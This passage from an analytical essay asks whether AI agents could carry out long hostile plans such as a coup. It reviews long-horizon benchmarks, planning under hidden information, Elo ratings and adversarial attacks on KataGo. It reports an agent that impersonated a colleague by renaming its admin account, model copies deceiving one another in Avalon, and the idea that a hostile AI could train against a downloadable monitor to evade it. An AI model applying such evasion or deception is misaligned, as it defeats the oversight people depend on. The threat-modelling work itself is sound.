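Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried a similar method on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of checkers swap places and no checker may move backwards. OpenAI's o4-mini got nearly every step right but failed more than half the time on a few hard ones, where voting confirmed the wrong move. Voting on isolated steps never solved the puzzle with 13 checkers on each side, which takes only 195 moves. When the model also looked eight moves ahead, it solved that puzzle in 76 per cent of runs.

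Different models failed at largely different steps. An AI system that could consult several models might therefore get past a step that would stop any number of copies of one model.

### Tasks made longer on purpose

Puzzles have exact rules, so it is uncertain how far these results apply to ordinary work. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai et al., 2026) studies more realistic tasks with a benchmark called HORIZON. It defines a task's intrinsic horizon as the fewest effective actions an optimal policy needs to complete it. Buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a shopping site has an intrinsic horizon of eight actions, however many extra clicks an agent makes.

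The researchers began with tasks that agents could already do, then lengthened them by inserting necessary steps or by combining several tasks into one. They collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on websites, operating systems, databases and a pair of simulated robot arms. In general, success held up or declined slowly at first and then fell sharply. The fall came very early on websites and later on operating systems and databases. The robot-arm results declined steeply from the start:

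| Robot-arm tasks | GPT-5-mini | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 93% | 96% |
| Second level | 41% | 26% |
| Third level | 26% | 11% |
| Longest | 7% | 4% |

If GPT-5-mini had a 93 per cent chance of completing each subtask and the subtasks were independent, its success rate would fall to 41 per cent only after about 12 subtasks. The second level added far fewer. One likely reason success fell so much is that the model had to write its whole plan before the simulator carried it out, so it could not see that a cube had landed in the wrong place and adjust its next move.

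The exact figures are uncertain. All are multiples of 1/27, which suggests only 27 attempts at each level. On websites and operating systems, the researchers also started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved every time in a first run. Some of those successes were probably lucky, which would make the later decline look steeper than it was.

Early planning mistakes were especially damaging because later steps depended on them. In one of the study's examples, an agent moving a database deletes the backup before it has finished copying the data. The intrinsic horizon counts that deletion as one action, the same as opening a menu. It measures necessary work better than the number of actions an agent takes, but it ignores how much each action puts at risk. Calculating it also requires knowing the optimal policy, which nobody knows for a coup or a long fraud.

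Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compared agents writing out a complete plan with agents acting step by step, where any impossible action ended the run. The best configuration solved 78 per cent of the solvable tasks when it wrote out a complete plan. When agents acted step by step, none solved more than 40 per cent.

This is surprising, because an agent acting step by step could have written the same plan first and then carried it out. It could also have checked the state of the task before every move, but the agents changed the state far more often than they checked it. They recognized unsolvable tasks in fewer than 10 per cent of runs. The models included weak ones such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so the results are poor evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

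Newer models still score lower as tasks involve more steps. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D worlds in which one event has to cause the next. On one set of these tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high at 13 steps as it did on short tasks, although it finishes week-long software tasks on METR's suite. Its score fell much less when it worked through OpenAI's coding tool, Codex CLI, so the software around a model can partly make up for this weakness.

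*Openhagen Worlds* (2026) tests scientific discovery in simulated worlds. A strong model solved most single questions and short campaigns but only 8 of 14 campaigns with eight stages. A scripted program solved 13 of the 14. In still longer campaigns, the stages shared one budget, so early spending left less for later stages. All 32 failed runs used up the budget, and in 29 of them the agent had not filled the notebook it could use as a memory.

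### A run with 98 actions and two outside changes

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) describes a run in which most of the actions hardly mattered. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent, which was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

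The run lasted 22 minutes and 98 actions, but only two actions changed anything outside the agent. The agent changed an account name and sent a message to the wrong person. Those actions decided the outcome, though the agent could have restored the name and written to the right colleague at any time. It failed because it never checked whether its message had reached Alex Turner.

This run was an illustration, separate from the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues analysed in detail. In those 95 runs, the first important error typically came 18 per cent of the way through. In 72 per cent of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it.

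Restoring the agent's own earlier state would have fixed the problem in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. The estimate of 30 tries for ten commitments assumes that an agent chooses differently the second time, but many of these agents would not have.

The study has two weaknesses. A single instance of Claude annotated each run, and the sample contains only failed runs. Successful runs may contain just as many early errors that the agents later corrected.

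### Does human time already reflect structure?

Defenders of time horizons can reply that people take longer on complicated tasks, so human time already reflects depth and branching. Wang, Wen and colleagues partly agree. They treat human duration as a measure of how demanding a task is, whereas the number of actions in a run also reflects the agent's mistakes. Under METR's rule, work that people can split up does not count as one long task, which also favours tasks with real depth.

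The defence is convincing for most software tasks. A programmer who faces three possible designs can try them one after another, and the time spent on each counts towards the task's human time, so branching makes the task longer.

It is much less convincing when people cannot try the options. Choosing a binding offer may take a negotiator ten minutes whether there are three possible offers or thirty, and a bad choice leads to failure rather than extra hours of work. METR calculates human times from successful attempts only, which leaves those failures out. Suppose ten negotiators each spend eight hours on the contract and only two win it. METR's method would put the human time at eight hours, the same as if all ten had won. If a negotiator could start again after every rejection, with the same one-in-five chance each time, winning would take an average of 40 hours.

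The lower success rates on METR's messier tasks also suggest that the time a task takes a human leaves something out. But irreversible mistakes are only one of the features in the messiness score, so the score cannot show how much those mistakes matter. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of more than 1,500 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) say it is contested whether human time on benchmarks carries over to messier work.

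METR could test the defence by rating its tasks for depth, branching and irreversible commitments, then checking whether the ratings predict success among tasks that take humans equally long. If they did not, human time would be good enough for predicting success on software tasks. The test would reveal less about hostile plans, because failing a run on METR's suite has no consequences for the agent.

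Counting a hostile plan's irreversible commitments separately from its hours would be more informative than measuring length alone. Suppose an AI system can repeat all the reversible work until it succeeds, and gets each irreversible commitment right 90 per cent of the time. It would complete a 2,000-hour plan with two such commitments 81 per cent of the time. It would complete a 200-hour plan with twenty of them only 12 per cent of the time, although that plan would look much easier if judged by length alone.

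## What changes when the situation is partly hidden or the goal is unclear?

Whether an agent gets an irreversible commitment right depends partly on what it knows at the time. In most of METR's tasks, the agent can open every file that matters. But someone planning a coup cannot find out for certain which officers are loyal, and even an office agent may have to guess what its user wants. Researchers call this partial observability, and their standard model of it shows when an agent should act and when it should find out more first.

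### Acting on a belief

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models decision-making when the situation is partly hidden. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) explains it with the example of a robot in an office building, where the corridors look much alike and the robot sometimes rolls further than intended.

A POMDP lists the possible states of the world, the actions open to the agent and the observations it might make. It also gives the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a turns state s into state s′, the probability O(s′, a, o) that the agent then observes o, and the reward for each action in each state. The agent never sees the state itself. It keeps a belief b, which assigns a probability to every state, and updates it after each action and observation:

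b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action. Multiplying by O gives more weight to the states that best explain the observation, and dividing by the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

In one of Kaelbling and colleagues' examples, a robot is in a row of four squares, the third of which is its goal. The other three look identical, and the robot is equally likely to start in any of them. It tries to move east, which works 90 per cent of the time and otherwise takes it west. If it does not see the goal, it should assign a probability of 10 per cent to the first square and 45 per cent each to the second and fourth. If it tries again and still sees no goal, it can be 74 per cent sure that it is in the fourth square, at the east end, even though neither view could distinguish that square from the first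 or second.

The same model covers unclear goals. What the user wants becomes part of the hidden state, and asking a question becomes an action that produces an observation.

### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues show the value of information with a small puzzle. An agent faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. Opening the door with the reward earns 10 points, and opening the door with the tiger loses 100. The agent can also listen, which loses 1 point and indicates the correct door 85 per cent of the time.

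An agent that opens a door at random can expect (10 − 100) / 2 = −45 points. The table shows how the expected score changes if the agent listens first and every signal points to the same side.

| Agreeing signals | Chance that the chosen door is safe | Expected value of opening it | After paying for listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −45 | −45 |
| 1 | 85% | −6.5 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 97% | +6.7 | +4.7 |
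| 3 | 99.5% | +9.4 | +6.4 |

After one signal the agent is probably right about the tiger, but it still should not open a door. The 15 per cent chance of losing 100 points outweighs the 85 per cent chance of winning 10. An agent that acts on whatever seems most likely would lose points here on average.

In the original puzzle, the tiger moves to a random door after each opening and the game continues. The best policy is to listen until one side leads by two signals, which earns an average of about 4 points per opening after subtracting the points lost to listening. An agent that could open only one door should wait for a lead of three, which earns about 5.2, because extra listening would not delay a later reward. A plan with one attempt therefore justifies more investigation than a task the agent will repeat.

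Poor information can make a task a mistake to attempt, however good the agent is at planning. If each signal is right only 65 per cent of the time, the best policy in the repeated game is to wait until one door leads by five signals. That takes about 15 signals on average, and each one takes away a point. Opening the door then gains about 5 points on average, so the agent loses about 10 points per opening. It keeps playing only because the game has no better option, and an agent that could quit should do so at once.

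### Plans with a branch for every observation

When an agent can see everything and its actions always work, a plan can be a fixed list of actions. Under partial observability, the agent needs a contingent plan, in which its actions depend on what it observes. The number of possible plans grows quickly, even with only two possible actions and two possible observations at each step.

| Steps | Fixed sequences | Contingent plans |
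|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 128 |
| 4 | 16 | 32,768 |
| 5 | 32 | 2,147,483,648 |

A four-step contingent plan specifies one first action, two second actions (one for each observation), four third actions and eight fourth actions. The planner therefore makes 15 choices between two actions, which gives 2^15, or 32,768, possible plans. Each extra step doubles the number of fixed sequences, but squares the number of contingent plans and doubles the result.

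*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proves more generally that hidden states make planning harder. When the agent can see the state, a computer can find the best policy in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. When part of the state is hidden, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. Nobody has a fast algorithm for such problems, and most computer scientists doubt one exists.

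According to *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, there is probably no fast algorithm that always finds even a nearly optimal policy, meaning one within a fixed distance of the best. The problem is somewhat easier if the search is restricted to policies that are short to write down. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* puts that version in a lower complexity class, though still a hard one.

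These are worst-case results, so they do not show that any particular plan is hard to find. Some POMDPs are easy. The two-step tiger problem has 27 contingent plans, but only five are ever the best choice for some belief. An agent can also plan again after each observation instead of writing out every branch in advance. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2012) describes the use of POMDPs in robot navigation, medical treatment and spoken dialogue. Engineers use them there without a guarantee of finding the best policy.

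The results apply to people too, and people have run companies, wars and conspiracies without solving a PSPACE-complete problem. An AI system trying to seize power would need only a workable plan, which may be much easier to find than the best one. So the theory explains why hidden information makes long plans harder, but we can't use it to work out how much harder they are for AI systems than for people. For that we need to test how well each notices that information is missing, chooses how to get it, and stops in time.

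### Software tasks with details removed

Benchmark tasks usually come with far more detail than real requests. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 requests that programmers typed to coding agents with 1,229 problems from the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. In 88 per cent of the real requests, the user stated only the problem, sometimes with a little context such as a link. The same was true of 7 per cent of the benchmark problems.

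Kim and colleagues then rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to match the real requests and kept the original tests. The average success rate of seven models fell from about 47 per cent on the original tasks to about 40 per cent on the rewritten ones. The drop was larger for repairing faults (9 percentage points) than for adding features (4 percentage points). On METR's average curve, the overall drop is equivalent to making the tasks about a third longer.

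That loss is small given how much detail is missing, partly because an agent can often recover the details by reading the code, and partly because many of them don't matter. Neither instructions for reproducing a fault nor a description of the user's computer made a measurable difference. But saying what the program should do instead raised success on repairs by 8 points, and explaining why the user wanted a new feature raised success by up to 7. Only about 5 per cent of real users gave this information.

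These figures measure how much performance drops when details are missing, but not whether the agents noticed the gaps. Some failures may also be unfair, because when a request leaves out the desired behaviour, an agent can choose a sensible interpretation and still fail tests written for another one. Most of the seven models were mid-priced, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the performance of the strongest systems may drop less.

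### Questions to a simulated user

An agent that notices that information is missing has to decide whether asking for it is worth the user's time. Suppose a failed repair loses the user an hour, and learning the desired behaviour raises the chance of success by 8 percentage points. Asking about that behaviour saves nearly five minutes on average, so it is worthwhile if the user can answer in less time than that. By the same reasoning, asking how to reproduce the fault would waste the user's time.

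*Asking What Matters* (2026) applies this idea to 700 software tasks with missing information. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, to estimate how much each kind of information helped. It found that asking too many questions had no benefit, because irrelevant answers cancelled out the gain from useful ones. It also considers whether users could answer the questions, which matters because some users have not decided what they want. One of the simulated users in *SWE-DIVE* (2026) gives broad instructions and leaves most decisions to the agent.

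*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tests a longer exchange. It takes 75 difficult tasks from three benchmarks and gives the full instructions to a second AI model, which plays the user as a demanding senior developer. This simulated user starts with a vague request, inspects the agent's code, and reveals further requirements one at a time. The finished code must pass the same checks as in the original task.

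| Model | Success with full instructions | Success with the simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% |

The two best models' success rates fell by about half. On METR's average curve, making the tasks a little over three times longer has the same effect.

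Most of this loss did not come from failing to discover the requirements. Given only the vague first request, the strongest models wrote plans that covered more than 80 per cent of the hidden goals, although the grading of plans was lenient. The final code from GPT-5.5 and both Claude models addressed more than 90 per cent of the goals on average. Raghavendra and colleagues examined 287 failed runs. About a third of the failure labels were for technical mistakes, another third were for requirements that the agent had been told about and then forgot, and only 14 per cent were for misunderstandings and bad assumptions. The exact shares are uncertain because GPT-5.5 assigned the labels and was also one of the tested models.

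In about 12 per cent of the labels, the simulated user was at fault because it had never mentioned a requirement. But when Raghavendra and colleagues used a simpler version of the user that gave the requirements on request, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each solved 29.3 per cent of the tasks, still far below their scores with full instructions.

These agents could find the information they needed, but over hundreds of steps they had trouble keeping track of it (maintaining a belief, in POMDP terms) and acting on it. The agents in OSWorld 2.0 had a similar weakness, and they also guessed when they should have asked.

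### Games with no instructions

In a POMDP, the agent knows the rules of its world and lacks only facts about the current state. In an unfamiliar setting, the rules may be hidden too. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced 135 small games to test whether agents can discover the rules.

Each game is a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and can sometimes click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy enough to work as a tutorial, and later levels combine the rules of earlier ones. The foundation had ten members of the public try each game and kept it only if at least two of them finished every level.

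The score depends on how many actions a player needs, compared with a typical human who completed the same level:

level score = min(1.15, human actions / AI actions)²

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25 per cent for the level. The foundation stops an agent that uses more than five times as many actions as the human, so any completed level earns at least about 4 per cent. Later levels count for more than early ones.

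Hidden rules also make it hard to separate skill from luck in the scores. In at least one level, an early choice could prevent a player from matching the lowest number of actions, however well they played afterwards. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, this was a problem for the original baseline, which was the second-best human player. ARC Prize now uses roughly the median player.

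The scores rose from almost nothing to almost perfect during 2026. Those from July onwards come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Month in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

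Part of the rise came from giving the models better memory. ARC Prize's standard set-up lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. An alternative set-up keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with the alternative, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for GPT-5.6. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, notes that GPT-6.2's perfect score also needed the alternative set-up. Kaelbling and colleagues' theory predicts that memory will matter, since an agent that forgets its past observations has no basis for its belief. But even the 62.7 per cent from the standard set-up is far above the spring's scores.

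Researchers disagree about what held the earlier models back. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that the main obstacle was perception, because models could not make out objects in a grid of numbers. The agent it describes cleared 143 of the 183 public levels, typically using about a quarter fewer actions on those levels than the human baseline. The ARC Prize Foundation had rejected this explanation in its original paper, because a hand-designed strategy raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97 per cent on one game without changing how the model saw the grid. The same strategy left it at zero on another game, so perception could still have been the obstacle there. If perception was the main obstacle, better exploration explains less of the rise in scores than it seems to.

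### Stopping too early or too late

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 runs by the two models, recorded in the spring, and describes two opposite errors in deciding when to stop investigating. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory too soon. In one game it won the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that clicking teleported its character. The second level required the real rule, which involved pushing and matching shapes, but Opus 4.7 kept applying the wrong one until it ran out of moves. GPT-5.5 more often thought of the right rule but didn't commit to it, and kept comparing the game to Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

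Both errors also appear in software work. In most of its runs on SWE-INTERACT, Kimi K2.6 submitted its code after the user's first correction, before receiving the remaining requirements. One agent in the simulated software company made the opposite mistake and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply.

By September the best model had largely overcome both errors, at least in these games. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that AI systems tend either to miss the rules altogether or to play about as efficiently as people do. It had expected them to need much more exploration than people even once they could win.

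Agents can also keep explicit records of what they have ruled out. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that tests a theory with a short burst of moves, then records it as confirmed or rejected. The system scored 75.56 per cent using a freely available model on a single graphics card.

### Does success follow human time?

RealSWE and SWE-INTERACT show how much agents' success falls without full instructions, but not whether agents do worse on tasks that take people longer. Researchers could check this fairly easily for part of RealSWE, because Kwa and colleagues have already calculated horizons on SWE-bench Verified. Fitting one horizon to the original tasks and another to the vaguer versions would show whether missing details matter more in longer tasks.

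In ARC-AGI-3, a typical human attempt took 7.4 minutes, and a typical successful attempt took 8.1 minutes. *VISTA* (2026) reports that the 486 participants had no special training and had at most 30 minutes per game.

AI scores did not follow these times. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's suite, and on METR's average curve a system with that horizon should complete 98 per cent of eight-minute tasks. But Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, too low for it to have completed more than a small part of the games. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra had a software horizon of about 40 hours, less than two doublings longer, and its ARC-AGI-3 score was nearly perfect. Nobody could have predicted the early failure or the sudden success from the software horizon.

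This is weaker evidence than it looks against using human time to measure how hard a task is for AI, because the ARC Prize Foundation deliberately looked for games that people learn quickly and AI systems don't. A search for exceptions will probably find some. But a hostile plan might also contain exceptions, and a time horizon measured on software tasks would not reveal them.

Human times are also misleading when people can guess. Suppose half the people who try a task guess after one minute and are right half the time, while the rest investigate for an hour and are right 97 per cent of the time. METR would then record a human time of about 15 minutes, because the lucky guesses lower the figure.

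### Will stronger models close the gap?

The best argument that AI models will learn to handle hidden information and unclear goals is how quickly they mastered ARC-AGI-3. Model strength seems to matter a great deal. Among Anthropic's models from the autumn of 2026, ARC Prize scores Haiku 5.5 at 2.82 per cent, Sonnet 5.5 at 72.44 per cent and Fable 5.2 at 97.72 per cent. The losses on software tasks are also modest when measured in months of progress. A threefold difference in task length is less than two doublings, or about six months at METR's newest rate, if work with vague instructions improves as fast as well-specified work. The best models in SWE-INTERACT date from the first half of 2026, so their successors may already have made up much of the loss.

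The argument against treating these tests as a measure of adversarial planning is that they make information easy to get. In ARC-AGI-3 the rules never change, nothing happens until the player acts, and the player can recover from most mistakes in a few extra moves. ARC Prize itself says that the games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. The simulated users in the software tests have the answers and are meant to reveal them. Someone planning in secret has few such sources, because asking an officer about his loyalty may give the plan away, and opponents may hide or falsify what the planner needs to know.

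A stronger model also can't learn what its observations don't contain. If the tiger's location were known, opening a door would earn 10 points each time, but even a perfect planner earns only about half that when it relies on signals that are 85 per cent accurate. A more capable agent might find better sources, for example by breaking into private records, or choose a plan that depends on fewer unknown facts. ARC-AGI-3 and the software tests don't measure how well agents do either.

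Whether scaling is enough therefore probably depends on the kind of information the agent needs. When an agent can experiment freely, as it can with a game or its own copy of some software, ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that stronger models will learn what they need. There is much less evidence about cases where each enquiry uses up limited resources or carries risk. Agents may still improve in those cases, but part of the improvement would be recognizing when not to act.

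## What changes when other agents work against the plan?

Unlike a fact that an agent is looking for, an opponent reacts to what the agent does. The difficulty of the task therefore depends on who the opponent is, and human working time stops being a good measure of it. A chess game between two club players might last three hours. A game between one of them and the world champion might take about as long, though the club player has almost no chance of winning.

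METR's procedure would not measure the difference. METR would ask skilled people to beat each opponent, then average the times of those who succeeded. If the few people able to beat the champion also needed about three hours, both tasks would count as three-hour tasks, and the fitted curve would assign an AI system the same probability of beating each opponent.

Someone might reply that beating a champion takes years of preparation, and that METR could count those years. But the champion prepares too. The economist Gordon Tullock described contests of this kind with a simple formula:

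p = x^r / (x^r + y^r)

Here p is one side's chance of winning, x is its effort, y is the opponent's effort, and r sets how strongly effort affects the result. With r = 1, 100 hours of preparation give a side an even chance against an opponent who has also prepared for 100 hours, but only a 10 per cent chance against one who has prepared for 900. If both sides double their hours, the odds stay the same.

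The formula is equivalent to p = σ(r · (log x − log y)), which has the same form as METR's curve, with the opponent's effort in place of the task's length. A task's length stays fixed once METR has timed it, but an opponent can increase its effort, as when a security team doubles its staff after hearing that AI attackers have improved.

### Elo ratings

Chess players measure difficulty by the strength of the opponent. In the system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised, each player has a rating R, and player A's expected score against player B is

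E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. After each game, a player's rating changes by K · (S − E), where K is a fixed step, S is the actual score and E is the expected score. With K at 20, a player facing someone rated 400 points higher gains about 18 points for a win and drops about 2 for a loss.

| Rating advantage | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
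| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

In the Elo rating system, a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one in favor of the stronger player. On METR's average curve, the odds of success fall by a factor of ten when a software task becomes about 14 times longer. Replacing an equal opponent with one rated 400 points higher therefore lowers the odds of success about as much as lengthening a one-hour task to 14 hours, even if the game takes no longer.

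### Best responses and exploitability

Elo ratings predict results against typical opponents. An opponent who knows how a player behaves can do better than the rating predicts by choosing the best response, the strategy that earns the most against that player. The player's exploitability is how much more the best response earns than the opponent would earn if both sides played perfectly.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player always chooses rock. At the player's club, nine of the ten other members always choose scissors and the tenth always chooses paper. The rock player wins 90 per cent of games, the score Elo's formula predicts for someone about 380 points stronger than the opposition. But anyone who switches to paper will beat the rock player every time. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the rock player's exploitability is 1, the worst possible. A player who picks each move at random with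 equal chances wins only a third of games at any club but has an exploitability of zero.

An agent can win 99 per cent of its games against a pool of opponents and still lose every game to an opponent that makes up 1 per cent of the pool, or to any opponent outside it. The average would be a fair guide if the agent met opponents at random, but people who discover a hostile plan will look for the response that defeats it.

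*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) tested agents on *Legends of Code and Magic*, a two-player card game made for programming contests. Agents that were closely matched head to head were 28 points apart when each faced a program trained to beat it. The exact gap is uncertain because the researchers trained only one such program per agent. Even in the head-to-head comparison, 1,000 games measured the win rate only to within 3 percentage points, or about 20 Elo points.

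### The defeat of superhuman Go programs

The best-known case of exploitability comes from Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture groups of stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo, which learned by playing against itself, uses a neural network to suggest moves and evaluate positions, and it searches ahead before each move.

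The researchers trained adversaries by having them play a frozen copy of KataGo. An adversary could query KataGo's network for its move in any position, but had no access to the network's weights. The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules.

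Wang and colleagues blocked that trick with a fixed rule and repeated the attack. The new adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won more than 97 per cent of games when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman, and 72 per cent when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Training the adversary took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

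Both adversaries lose to human amateurs. A human expert learned the second trick and, without a computer's help, used it to beat several superhuman programs. KataGo was far better than any human on average, but it had a weakness that many weaker players would have noticed.

Wang and colleagues had expected KataGo to be unusually hard to exploit. It was far stronger than any human player, and because Go is adversarial, a program's average results should be a good guide to its worst ones. In theory, an idealized form of self-play also ends in a strategy that nobody can exploit, but KataGo's training had not produced one.

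Later attempts to repair the weakness only partly succeeded. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, each against newly trained attackers. In the first, KataGo's developer had added hand-made examples of the ring attack to the program's training. In the second, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. In the third, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design was causing the weakness.

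| Defence | Positions the defender examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made examples, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made examples, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, the same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

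The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81 per cent of games against a defender with little search won almost none when the defender searched eight times as much. But that attacker had trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing, and the attacker that won 91 per cent of its games had used about 6 per cent. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring trick, which people could see were related but the programs had to learn almost from scratch each time.

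In the nine-round procedure, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them once they had stopped changing. The side that moved last usually won, so a system that could no longer change was at a serious disadvantage against an opponent who could study it. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update while an attacker is still learning, which would remove part of the attacker's advantage.

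This result affects both sides of a takeover attempt. A developer can run a copy of its own model through thousands of staged situations, much as the attackers did with KataGo, and may find a simple way to make a very capable system blunder. A hostile AI system cannot practise against a frozen copy of a government, but it may be able to practise against an automated monitor, especially one that anybody can download. Defenders should expect such a monitor's average detection rate to overstate how well it will do against an attacker that has studied it.

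### Poker, Stratego and Diplomacy

Developers of poker programs try to keep exploitability low from the start. One method, counterfactual regret minimization, has a program play itself repeatedly and choose an action more often if that action would have done better in earlier hands. Tseng and colleagues note that programs using this method have beaten professionals. In the best-known match, in January 2017, a program called Libratus beat four of the best players over 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em.

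Libratus played highly skilled humans who compared notes between sessions and looked for weaknesses. Overnight, Libratus improved its play in situations that they had tried to exploit, an advantage that the frozen KataGo lacked.

Good results against other programs would have been much weaker evidence. Also in 2017, Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling tested several leading no-limit poker programs against a simple search for a profitable response. Some of them lost more to it than they would have by folding every hand.

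In the board game Stratego, players cannot see what their opponent's pieces are. A program called DeepNash reached expert human level in 2022 by approximating an unexploitable strategy, although the game's tree of possible moves is 10^175 times larger than Go's. Strong play is therefore possible despite hidden information and a huge number of possibilities. But DeepNash and Libratus could practise without limit under fixed rules, and the planner of a coup would have neither advantage.

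Diplomacy adds alliances and promises that nobody has to keep. Seven players negotiate privately and then reveal their moves at the same time. In 2022, Meta tested a program called Cicero in 40 online games against people who did not know one of the players was a machine. Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

These opponents could adapt during a game, but their skill varied, and few would have had reason to look for a machine's weaknesses. Cicero was also built only for Diplomacy. But in Diplomacy, unlike in two-player games, a player who gets ahead gives the other six a reason to unite. An agent planning a takeover has the same problem, and an Elo rating from two-player games would not measure how well it handles this.

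### Deception among copies of the same model

More recent studies use general-purpose language models, usually without human opponents. Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, ran 188 games of Avalon, in which a few secret saboteurs try to spoil missions while the other players try to identify them. Every player was a copy of OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In most games, the copies kept notes about one another from earlier games, written after the roles were revealed.

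Players used these notes. In one series of 50 games, the two players with the best reputations joined 46 per cent more missions per game than the two with the worst. By game 35, some players were warning that a trusted pair might be saboteurs this time.

The model also deceived more patiently when it reasoned for longer. At medium or high reasoning effort, saboteurs let an early mission succeed, which builds trust, in 9 of 12 games. At low effort, they did so in 27 of 76 comparable games, and in none of the six games run as a direct comparison.

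The saboteurs chose a more sophisticated strategy, but this is weak evidence that they became better at deceiving skilled opponents. Copies of the same model played both sides in every game, so if a new model improved equally at lying and at catching liars, its saboteurs might win no more often than before.

*CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) puts two populations with opposed aims in a simplified New York City. 150 navigators tried to reach destinations, while 100 persuaders, whom the navigators could not identify, tried to talk them into passing advertising billboards. Both groups started as the small open model Qwen3-4B and trained over ten rounds on records of earlier encounters.

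The share of navigators who arrived rose from 46 to 57.3 per cent. Even in the best round, 70.7 per cent passed a billboard on the way, although navigators rejected more than 90 per cent of the persuaders' suggestions to go straight to one.

Repeated exposure could explain much of the difference. An agent that resists each suggestion 90 per cent of the time has a 72 per cent chance of following at least one of twelve, if its responses are independent. Some navigators may also have passed a billboard by accident. Three AI judges who read the navigators' routes mostly agreed on how purposeful each navigator was, but agreed much less on how far others had manipulated it. Resistance to manipulation would therefore be hard to score in a benchmark.

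The two sides in this study adapted to each other, but neither was skilled by the standards of 2026. The results suggest that measuring safety one encounter at a time can make an agent look much safer than it is over a long task. They cannot show how well a leading model would do against experienced human fraudsters.

### Rivals and suppliers in Vending-Bench

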